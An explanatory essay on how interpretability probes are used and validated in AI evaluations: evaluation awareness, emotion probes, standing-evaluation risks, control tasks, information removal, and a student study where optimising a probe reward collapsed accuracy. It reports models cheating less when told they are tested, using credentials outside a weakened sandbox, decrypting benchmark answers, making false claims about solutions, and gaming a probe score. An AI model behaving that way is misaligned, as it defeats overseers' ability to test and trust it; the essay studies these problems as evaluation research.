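For example, a figure of 35% could mean that awareness appeared in 70% of transcripts and influenced a choice in half of those. The figure would rise to 43% if awareness spread to 86% of transcripts, or if it stayed at 70% but influenced a choice 61% of the time. The developer would need to report both how often awareness appeared and how often it influenced a choice to distinguish these cases.

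The score also doesn't show whether the choices became better or worse. cheema mainly criticises the card for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell how much to discount the model's good results.

An outside experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), measured the effect on behaviour by adding information instead of suppressing it. peralice gave models a task that allowed cheating, with and without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative; it took a couple of days, and the comparison used one artificial environment.

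Fable 5.2 still cheated in a third of the runs without the line, so the environment alone apparently didn't look enough like a test to deter it. A developer could combine the two methods by adding the line and then suppressing the "testing" direction. If cheating returned to about 34%, and suppressing random features had no such effect, the line would probably be changing behaviour through that representation.

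Awareness of being tested makes some of Anthropic's other results harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a restricted environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, down from 21% for Mythos 5.1. Some of this improvement might come from recognising the test. But Opus 5.5 had a rate of 3.3% with almost the same awareness score as Mythos 5.1. This is weak evidence because the awareness scores come from different scenarios, but it suggests that models can do much better on the sandbox test without a comparable rise in awareness.

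Anthropic acknowledges that its measures may miss some evaluation awareness. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company, in its 2026 Risk Report, considers it possible that models recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe.

### Emotion probes as measures of welfare

Anthropic also uses probes to assess its models' welfare, though it is deeply uncertain whether Claude has experiences that matter morally. For Mythos Preview, it applied emotion probes to questions about the model's circumstances. It also interviewed the model, observed its behaviour, and had a clinical psychiatrist and an outside organisation, Eleos AI Research, assess it. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview appeared to be the most psychologically settled model it had trained, with some remaining concerns. The card also covers distress after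 failed tasks and behaviour driven by that distress.

A probe reading for sadness may show only that the model represents the concept of sadness. The emotion vectors in Anthropic's steering experiments on the same model came from stories about characters who felt an emotion, so they might respond to a character's feelings, the user's, or any the model itself has. Researchers could test this with prompts that attribute the same emotion to different people. Even if the vectors responded differently depending on who had the emotion, this would not show whether the model feels anything.

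Emotion probes are also limited in coverage, because researchers can fit one only for an emotion they have thought of and can illustrate with examples. If a model had a state with no close human equivalent, every probe could give a normal reading. Adding probes for more human emotions would help only if the state partly resembled one of them.

Emotion probes and self-reports may also share an error. If training teaches a model to answer questions about its situation calmly, a probe applied to those answers will detect the calm language, so its agreement with the self-report adds little evidence. Measuring the activations before the model answers reduces this problem, although the planned answer may already affect them.

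The steering results are a practical reason not to optimise for these readings. Adding the "peaceful" vector made destructive actions more likely, so selecting a model for calm readings might improve its welfare score but make its behaviour worse.

### Auditing without a chosen concept

A fixed set of probes cannot detect a problem that nobody thought to build a probe for. Natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in prose, could help auditors find such problems. An auditor could look for unexpected themes in the descriptions, then test each one with a probe or a steering experiment. The tests are necessary because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often contain false details.

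Using the method on every token takes a lot of compute. A description can be about 500 tokens long, so describing each activation in a 10,000-token transcript could produce 5 million tokens of text. An auditor therefore has to choose which positions to examine. A few short runs of adjacent tokens may be more useful than the same number of isolated tokens, because they show which themes recur.

The descriptions are also difficult to turn into a stable score. The network that writes them, the describer, starts as a copy of the model under study, so a new model normally needs a new describer. If more descriptions mention suspicion of a test than before, the model may have become more suspicious, or the new describer may be more likely to mention suspicion. Running each describer on activations with known content would help separate these explanations.

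### What repetition adds, and what can go wrong

A single reading is hard to interpret without a comparison. The score of 43% for Mythos 5.2 would be much less informative without the three lower scores. Repeated measurements during training can also help developers find when a change occurred. If a feature for fake content grows sharply between two snapshots, they can examine the training data used between them.

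Having two versions of a model also allows tests that one version does not. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used a technique that exaggerates the difference between models. It adjusts the logits, the raw scores for possible next tokens, as follows:

amplified = new + α × (new − old)

If a token's logit is 1 in the old model and 2 in the new one, amplification at α = 1 raises it to 3. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the old model, amplification made remarks about testing more common and often earlier. It also made the new model blunter with users who stated incorrect facts, which Anthropic thinks is probably a side effect of training against sycophancy. The technique uses outputs rather than activations, but it shows how comparison with a baseline can make rare changes easier to find.

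Routine use also gives people more opportunities to react to a measurement, and gives the measurement more time to go out of date.

| Risk | Benchmarks and behavioural tests | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Developers select checkpoints or data by the score | Observed in part: they use results to intervene in training | Conjectured for standing evaluations |
| An old version goes stale | Observed: near-perfect scores leave little room to compare models | Shown in experiments |
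| A new version breaks comparability | Observed: a better detector changed published scores | Shown in experiments |
| Test material enters training data | Leaks onto the web observed | Conjectured |
| A quiet result gives false reassurance | One observed case | Conjectured |

The first risk can arise even if nobody includes a probe in the reward. Anthropic ran many of its safeguard evaluations throughout Sonnet 4.5's training so that it could follow trends and intervene before the final snapshot. This is sensible, but a probe used this way would gradually become part of the selection process, and its score would no longer be independent evidence of honesty.

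Probes can go stale after a little further training, which is a reason to refit them. But in Wehner and Fritz's toxicity experiment, newly fitted probes did worse than old ones on the same model. A company that used the old probe for last year's model and the new one for this year's could therefore have reported a decline caused by the change of probe.

Published tests can leak. In Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. Answers to such benchmarks also spread through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues. Developers train on text from the web, so a probe's labelled examples could end up in training data too. The model might then represent those examples as familiar test items, and the probe could keep classifying them correctly after it had stopped detecting new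 cases of deception.

A good record can also lead people to dismiss the alarms that remain. peralice found that Fable 5.2's cheating rate was near zero in almost every environment of another benchmark, and at first suspected that the few flagged cases were grader mistakes. Closer inspection showed that the model had made false claims about which numbers its solutions used. People could similarly dismiss an alarm from a probe that has raised none for several releases, especially if each investigation takes expert time.

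### Keeping a standing evaluation usable

The most direct way to check a probe that raises no alarms is to include known bad cases in every round. If a probe raises no alarms in 1,000 transcripts and catches 90% of bad cases, the rate of bad cases is probably below about 0.33%. If it catches only 20%, the limit rises to 1.5%. Evaluators can estimate the catch rate from the known bad cases, but not from the 1,000 transcripts alone.

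Estimating a probe's detection rate takes a fair number of planted cases. If a probe catches 9 of 10, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 55% to nearly 100%. If it catches 45 of 50, the range narrows to about 78–97%. Someone has to create and check these cases, and artificial deception may be easier to detect than deception that arises in training. Earlier snapshots of a model can supply some more natural cases. Anthropic's earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 occasionally misbehaved without steering, so its transcripts could have been used to test later probes.

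Planted cases can also become outdated, so the evaluators need freshly labelled transcripts from the new model. As the model's behaviour improves, they have to label more transcripts to find each bad example. If one transcript in 1,000 is deceptive, finding 50 examples by random sampling means labelling about 50,000 transcripts. Labelling only the transcripts that the probe flags would take much less work, but the evaluators would never find the deceptive ones it misses. A compromise is to label all the flagged transcripts and a random sample of the rest, sampling more heavily just below the threshold. The evaluators then have to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

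When evaluators replace a probe, they can run the old and new versions together for one round. Suppose the old probe flags 12% of model A's transcripts and 9% of model B's, while the new probe flags 18% and 15%. Both probes show a three-point fall from A to B. Comparing the old probe's result for A with the new probe's result for B would instead show a rise from 12% to 15%. Running both probes doubles the work for that round, and if they show changes in opposite directions, the evaluators still have to find out why.

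They also need a record of the exact model snapshot, data, layer, weights and threshold behind each figure. The changelog of the Opus 4.6 card contains an example from the BrowseComp benchmark. After improving its detector for leaked answers, Anthropic marked three more single-agent solutions as wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a multi-agent version, it found 11 affected problems and reran them with the leaks removed. Eight answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24, so the choice of correction rule made a larger difference than either published change. A record also helps catch simpler mistakes, such as a quotation that Anthropic removed from the Mythos Preview card because it came from Opus 4.6.

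Publishing all of this would make leaks more likely, but withholding it would make the results harder to check. A developer can publish the method, sample sizes and error rates, and give the test cases only to outside evaluators who agree to keep them confidential. According to Help Net Security, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. Testing a probe would require deeper access, either to the model's activations or to a system that runs the probe on the evaluators' own examples.

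Inside the company, a separate team can hold the probe and report only whether a candidate model passes. This makes it harder for developers to adapt to the score, but also to find the cause of a failure. Repeated attempts weaken the protection. A model with a serious problem might fail the test 90% of the time. If developers submit five such models and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The team should limit the number of attempts and publish how many there were.

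Evaluators should decide in advance what each result will mean. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes this point about Anthropic's biology tests, where scores keep rising but it is unclear how high they would have to go to trigger the next threshold. Evaluators could agree, for example, to retire a probe if it catches fewer than 80% of planted cases, if developers use its score in training, or if its test material appears online. Retiring a probe interrupts the series of comparable results and can remove a familiar warning signal just when a new model needs testing, so a replacement has to be ready beforehand. After a test is retired, the developer can publish its cases so that outsiders can check the earlier results.

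## Fitting the claim to the evidence

To decide in advance what a result will mean, evaluators need to know which claims it could support. "The model represents deception" could mean any of the five claims below, and evidence for one may not support the next.

| Claim | Test | Result that defeats it | Wording that remains justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept can be decoded | Compare the probe with one trained on control labels, then try new kinds of text | The control probe does as well, or the real one fails on new text | "This probe separated these labels on this dataset" |
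| The model uses it | Remove the information, confirm that a refitted probe fails, and measure behaviour | Behaviour barely changes, or removing random directions does as much harm | "The information is available at this layer" |
| Changing it changes the behaviour specifically | Edit the representation, and compare with control edits and unrelated tasks | Control edits work as well, or unrelated abilities change as much | "This edit altered the output" |
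| The signal survives optimisation | Train or select on the score, then label new outputs independently | The score improves but the behaviour does not | "The signal was accurate before optimisation" |
| Scores are comparable across models | Score labelled cases from each model | Models with equal scores behave differently | "The probe separated cases within each model tested" |

The claims run roughly from weakest to strongest, but a later one does not always depend on an earlier one. For example, a probe could remain reliable as a reward even if the model never uses the direction the probe measures.

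### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the random-label control to detect probes that memorise their examples. They tested it on probes that used representations from ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. "Run" might be labelled an adjective in every sentence, whether it was really a noun or a verb. Grammar doesn't predict these labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

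A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, whose labels are meaningless, for a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Its high accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo because it did nearly as well on the control. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Linear probes were 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second but 5.4 points less selective, so the two measures rank the layers differently.

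Later work questioned whether high accuracy on random labels always comes from the probe itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) turned probing into a prompting task and got 74% on random labels, only 20 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this was the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether using random labels guarantees that the representation contributes nothing to the score. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. Memorising random labels takes a more complicated probe, which increases the number of bits, so two probes with equal accuracy can get different results.

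Another limit of selectivity, which matters more for deception probes, is that comparison with random labels only exposes memorisation. High selectivity is therefore weaker evidence that the representation encodes the property than *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests. The insurance company's probe might detect the instruction to mislead instead of the deception, and it would still be much more accurate than a probe trained on random labels.

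*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that can catch this kind of shortcut. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will let the model solve a task when researchers patch them in. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The study therefore trains a control probe on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. This probe can learn only that early positions do better. The real probes beat it in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 in AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

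The insurance engineers could do the same by shuffling labels among texts with the same instruction. If every text with an instruction to mislead is labeled "deceptive", the shuffle changes nothing, the control probe matches the real one, and the selectivity is zero. The engineers would learn that they cannot use their data to separate deception from the instruction.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoid using correct labels. They train a model by reinforcement learning with random rewards and see whether it improves. Any improvement must draw on what the model and the prompt already contain, since the rewards carry no information about which answers are right. In one test, they trained two versions of the OLMo model on the same replies and random rewards. The later version gained 13.7 percentage points on average and the earlier one 2.9. The method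 resolves Hewitt and Liang's worry about labels, but it measures what training can bring out of a whole model, so it cannot replace a probe of a particular layer. Results also varied widely between runs, and the paper's most striking figures come from the best ones.

### Removing what the probe reads

A model can encode a property that is useless for its task. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a property had the same value in every example and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations.

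Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed information from the activations of the language model BERT to test whether the model used it. They fitted a linear probe to the activations, projected out its directions, and repeated this with new probes on what was left until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table shows the results for the last layer when the input included the word BERT had to predict. BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94%.

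| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Parts of speech, fine | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Parts of speech, coarse | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Named entities | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

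The probes detected phrase boundaries well, but removing the phrase-boundary information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removal, although six is a small sample.

The evidence that BERT uses the information is strongest for parts of speech. When BERT had to guess hidden words, removing coarse parts of speech cut its accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, while removing random directions left it at 73%. In some sentences it replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Removing grammatical relations cut accuracy to 7%, but this is much weaker evidence because it took out 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's activations, and random removal was almost as destructive. Elazar and colleagues also gave the removed labels back to the model and retrained its final step. This restored accuracy for coarse parts of speech but brought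 it only to 74% for grammatical relations, so the removal had also taken out other information.

Removing encoded information is a crude intervention, and *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) instead changes the information to a different value. In an earlier study covered in Belinkov's review, Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted a model's activations using a probe for whether a subject was singular or plural, and the model got better at choosing the matching verb. Unlike the phrase-boundary result, this shows that models sometimes use the information a probe decodes.

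### Why a failed intervention proves little

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that a small effect from removing one direction does not show that the model doesn't use the concept, because the information is usually still there. Many studies make this inference after removing only one direction. Suppose an activation stores the same value twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Projecting out that number leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second number. If the later layers use the second number, the model's behaviour stays the same even though it depends on y. If they use the first, the behaviour collapses even though y is still available.

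Jiang checked this in small models trained on simple sequence tasks, such as tracking whether a string has contained an odd or even number of ones. After Jiang removed one direction, refitted probes recovered their original accuracy. On two of the tasks, the models lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy above chance, which looks like evidence that they did not use the information. Jiang then removed directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues had done. In nine of ten combinations of model and task, the models lost 78–98% of that accuracy, compared with at most 4% when Jiang removed the same number of random directions.

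A direction can also be a bad target because of how researchers fitted it. They often rescale each number in the activation by its standard deviation σ before fitting, which means that the weight on the original number is

w_original = w_rescaled / σ

If two numbers have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and a probe gives each a weight of 1 after rescaling, its weights on the original numbers are 0.1 and 10. The probe's direction then points almost entirely along the number that hardly varies, so projecting out that direction leaves the other number nearly unchanged. In a pretrained model with 130 million parameters, Jiang found that the probe's direction carried no more variation than a random one. Removing the probe's direction lowered performance by 0.02%, but removing 256 directions eliminated 89% of the accuracy above chance.

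Even thorough removal is limited, because the repeated method removes only what a linear probe can read, and later layers may rebuild the property from what remains. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6–13 points. The choice of layer also matters, since removing phrase boundaries from the last layer had no effect, but removing them from some middle layers lowered accuracy somewhat when the words were hidden.

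A null result is informative when a test shows that the information was removed. In one of Jiang's runs, a new probe scored 51.4% after the removal of 23 directions, against 50% for guessing, and the model still solved the task. That is good evidence that the model did not need the information in linear form at that layer. In most other cases, a researcher can only report that a particular edit, at a particular layer and strength, did not change a particular behaviour.

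### When an edit works for the wrong reason

Makelov and colleagues described the opposite problem in 2023. According to Jiang's summary, they found that patching part of an activation can change a model's output as if a feature had changed, even though the effect runs through a parallel pathway that is normally dormant.

Patching can make a concept appear to control a model's behaviour when it does not. For example, an activation might consist of two numbers. The first is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0 in ordinary use, although later layers would respond if it changed. A researcher suspects that the direction (1, 1) carries the concept, and replaces the part of one activation along that direction with the matching part from another. Patching from (1, 0) into (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). The output changes because the second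 number is now 1, which never happens in ordinary use.

Patching the two numbers separately would expose the problem, because neither patch changes the output. This check isn't decisive in a real network, which might use two parts of a representation only in combination. Sharkey and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues dispute the original findings, so it is unclear how often the illusion affects published results.

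The distinction matters less to a developer who only wants a steering handle, because an edit that reliably prevents deception is useful whichever pathway it works through. The same direction may still be a poor monitor, since in the example the part of it that produces the effect never varies in ordinary text.

### Finding a fact and editing it

The layer that holds a fact is not always the best layer to edit, although researchers sometimes assume it is. Causal tracing, a common way to find that layer, damages the input, restores the original activation in one place, and measures how much of the answer comes back. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the result does not predict which layer is best to edit. One possible reason is that an edit elsewhere can override the stored fact before the model produces its answer.

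Jiang later found a similar mismatch between where a probe is accurate and where removing its direction does damage. In Pythia-160M, a probe for how deeply brackets were nested was most accurate at layer 11, with 98.8%. Removing the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7, where it lowered performance by 30 points, compared with 0.4 for a random direction. In a Mamba model, the probe reached 99.0% at layer 23, but removal there lowered performance by less than one point, compared with 46 at layer 19. Each test removed only a single direction, so the results show how easily an edit disturbs each layer, not where the computation takes place. The lesson is to choose the layer for a monitor by its accuracy on new text and the layer for an edit by the effect of editing there.

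### One probe in several roles

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) tests the same probe in several of the uses described so far. It is an unreviewed student report for a Stanford course, based mostly on one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The model played Countdown, a game of combining three or four given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A simple program can check every answer exactly, so the students always knew when the probe was wrong.

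After ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers, a linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.98. Using the probe to choose the best of 16 answers to each problem raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. When the model answered only the half of the problems with the highest probe scores, 98% of its answers were correct. Choosing the best of 16 is already mild optimisation for a high probe score, and the scores remained useful under it.

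Adding the probe's direction to the activation did not make answers more accurate. At three strengths, accuracy was 7 points lower, 2 points higher and 3 points lower than with a random push. But each condition had only 97 prompts, so each difference has a margin of error of about 14 points. The students edited one direction at one layer, after the model had finished its reasoning. If the direction encodes the model's estimate of its own success, pushing it might change how confident the model sounds or whether it tries again, without improving the arithmetic. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think this edit helps, but it cannot show that the model ignores the representation.

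The students then used the probe's score as the only reward. Over 100 steps, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 while the share of correct answers fell from 57% to 32%. The report emphasises this 25-point loss, but accuracy fell more on separate test problems, from 55.0% to 23.6%. In a second run, which started from a weaker version of the model, accuracy fell from 29.0% to 7.3%.

The probe had apparently learned to recognise the style of correct answers. The students counted seven markers of structured reasoning, such as "step by step" and numbered lists. After ordinary training, 15% of replies contained at least three of them, and the count correlated with correctness at 0.32. In the second run every reply contained at least three, and the correlation fell to 0.03. Representation drift may have contributed too, because the probe read from a copy of the model that the students kept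 replacing with the latest version.

Yeung and Ramaswamy's results do not establish their conclusion that "the less policy-gradient access the probe receives, the better the outcome", which they claim holds regardless of the task. They never ran the design with the least access, which would use the probe only to reduce noise in the updates. Two intermediate designs avoided the collapse. One multiplied the probe's score by the exact checker's, so that a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1. The other used the probe to pick which four of eight replies to learn from. The first gained 2.8 points over ordinary training and the second 1.5, the reverse of the predicted order, and neither gain was significant in the analysis that counted one reply per problem.

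The report also claims that training on the probe made its direction a cause of correct answers, because pushing along that direction after training gave accuracy 8.3 points higher than a random push did. Most of that gap arose because the random push lowered accuracy from 23.7% to 17.0%, while pushing along the probe's direction raised it only to 25.3%. At double the strength, the probe's direction did worse than the random one.

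A probe can rank each model's answers well without its average scores being comparable between models. In the training logs, at the start of the two reward runs, the probe's average score was 0.45 for the stronger model and 0.47 for the weaker one, which would suggest they were about equally good, although their averages from the exact checker were 0.57 and 0.30. A probe trained on the weaker model still ranked the stronger model's answers well, with an AUROC of 0.95.

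Separate claims for each use fit the evidence better than the summary "the model has an internal verifier that is safe to read but not to optimise", which is too broad.

| Use | Justified claim |
|---|---|
| Reading correctness | In this model, a linear probe separated correct from incorrect Countdown answers on new problems |
| Choosing among answers | Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised accuracy by 12 points, and by 9 in a model three times as large |
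| Steering | Pushing along one direction after the reasoning had no clear effect on accuracy, in a test that could have missed a moderate one |
| Sole reward | In two runs of 100 steps, the score approached its maximum while test accuracy fell by 31 and 22 points |
| Reward combined with an exact checker | One run avoided the collapse, with no clear gain over the checker alone |
| Comparing models | Average scores did not track accuracy across two versions of the model |

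### A reporting template

A single study can use the same record as a standing evaluation, with entries added for interventions and optimisation. The example below covers the Stanford probe when it is used to select which problems the model should answer. A team that changes the model, the data or the optimisation should validate the probe again before repeating the claim.

| Entry | What to state | Example |
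|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact snapshot that produced the activations | Qwen2.5-0.5B after 100 steps of reinforcement learning on Countdown |
| Data | Source, labels and number of test cases | 406 new problems with 16 answers each, labelled by an exact checker |
| Layer | Layer and token position | Layer 16, at the token that ends the reasoning |
| Threshold | The cut-off and its measured results | 0.86, which gives answers to about half the problems, 98% of them correct |
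| Intervention | Edit, strength, control and result | Push along the probe's direction at three strengths; no clear difference from a random push on 97 prompts |
| Optimisation applied | Any training or selection that used the score | None before this test; the claim does not cover models trained on the score |
| Last validation | Date of the latest test on fresh labels | June 2026, the date of the report |
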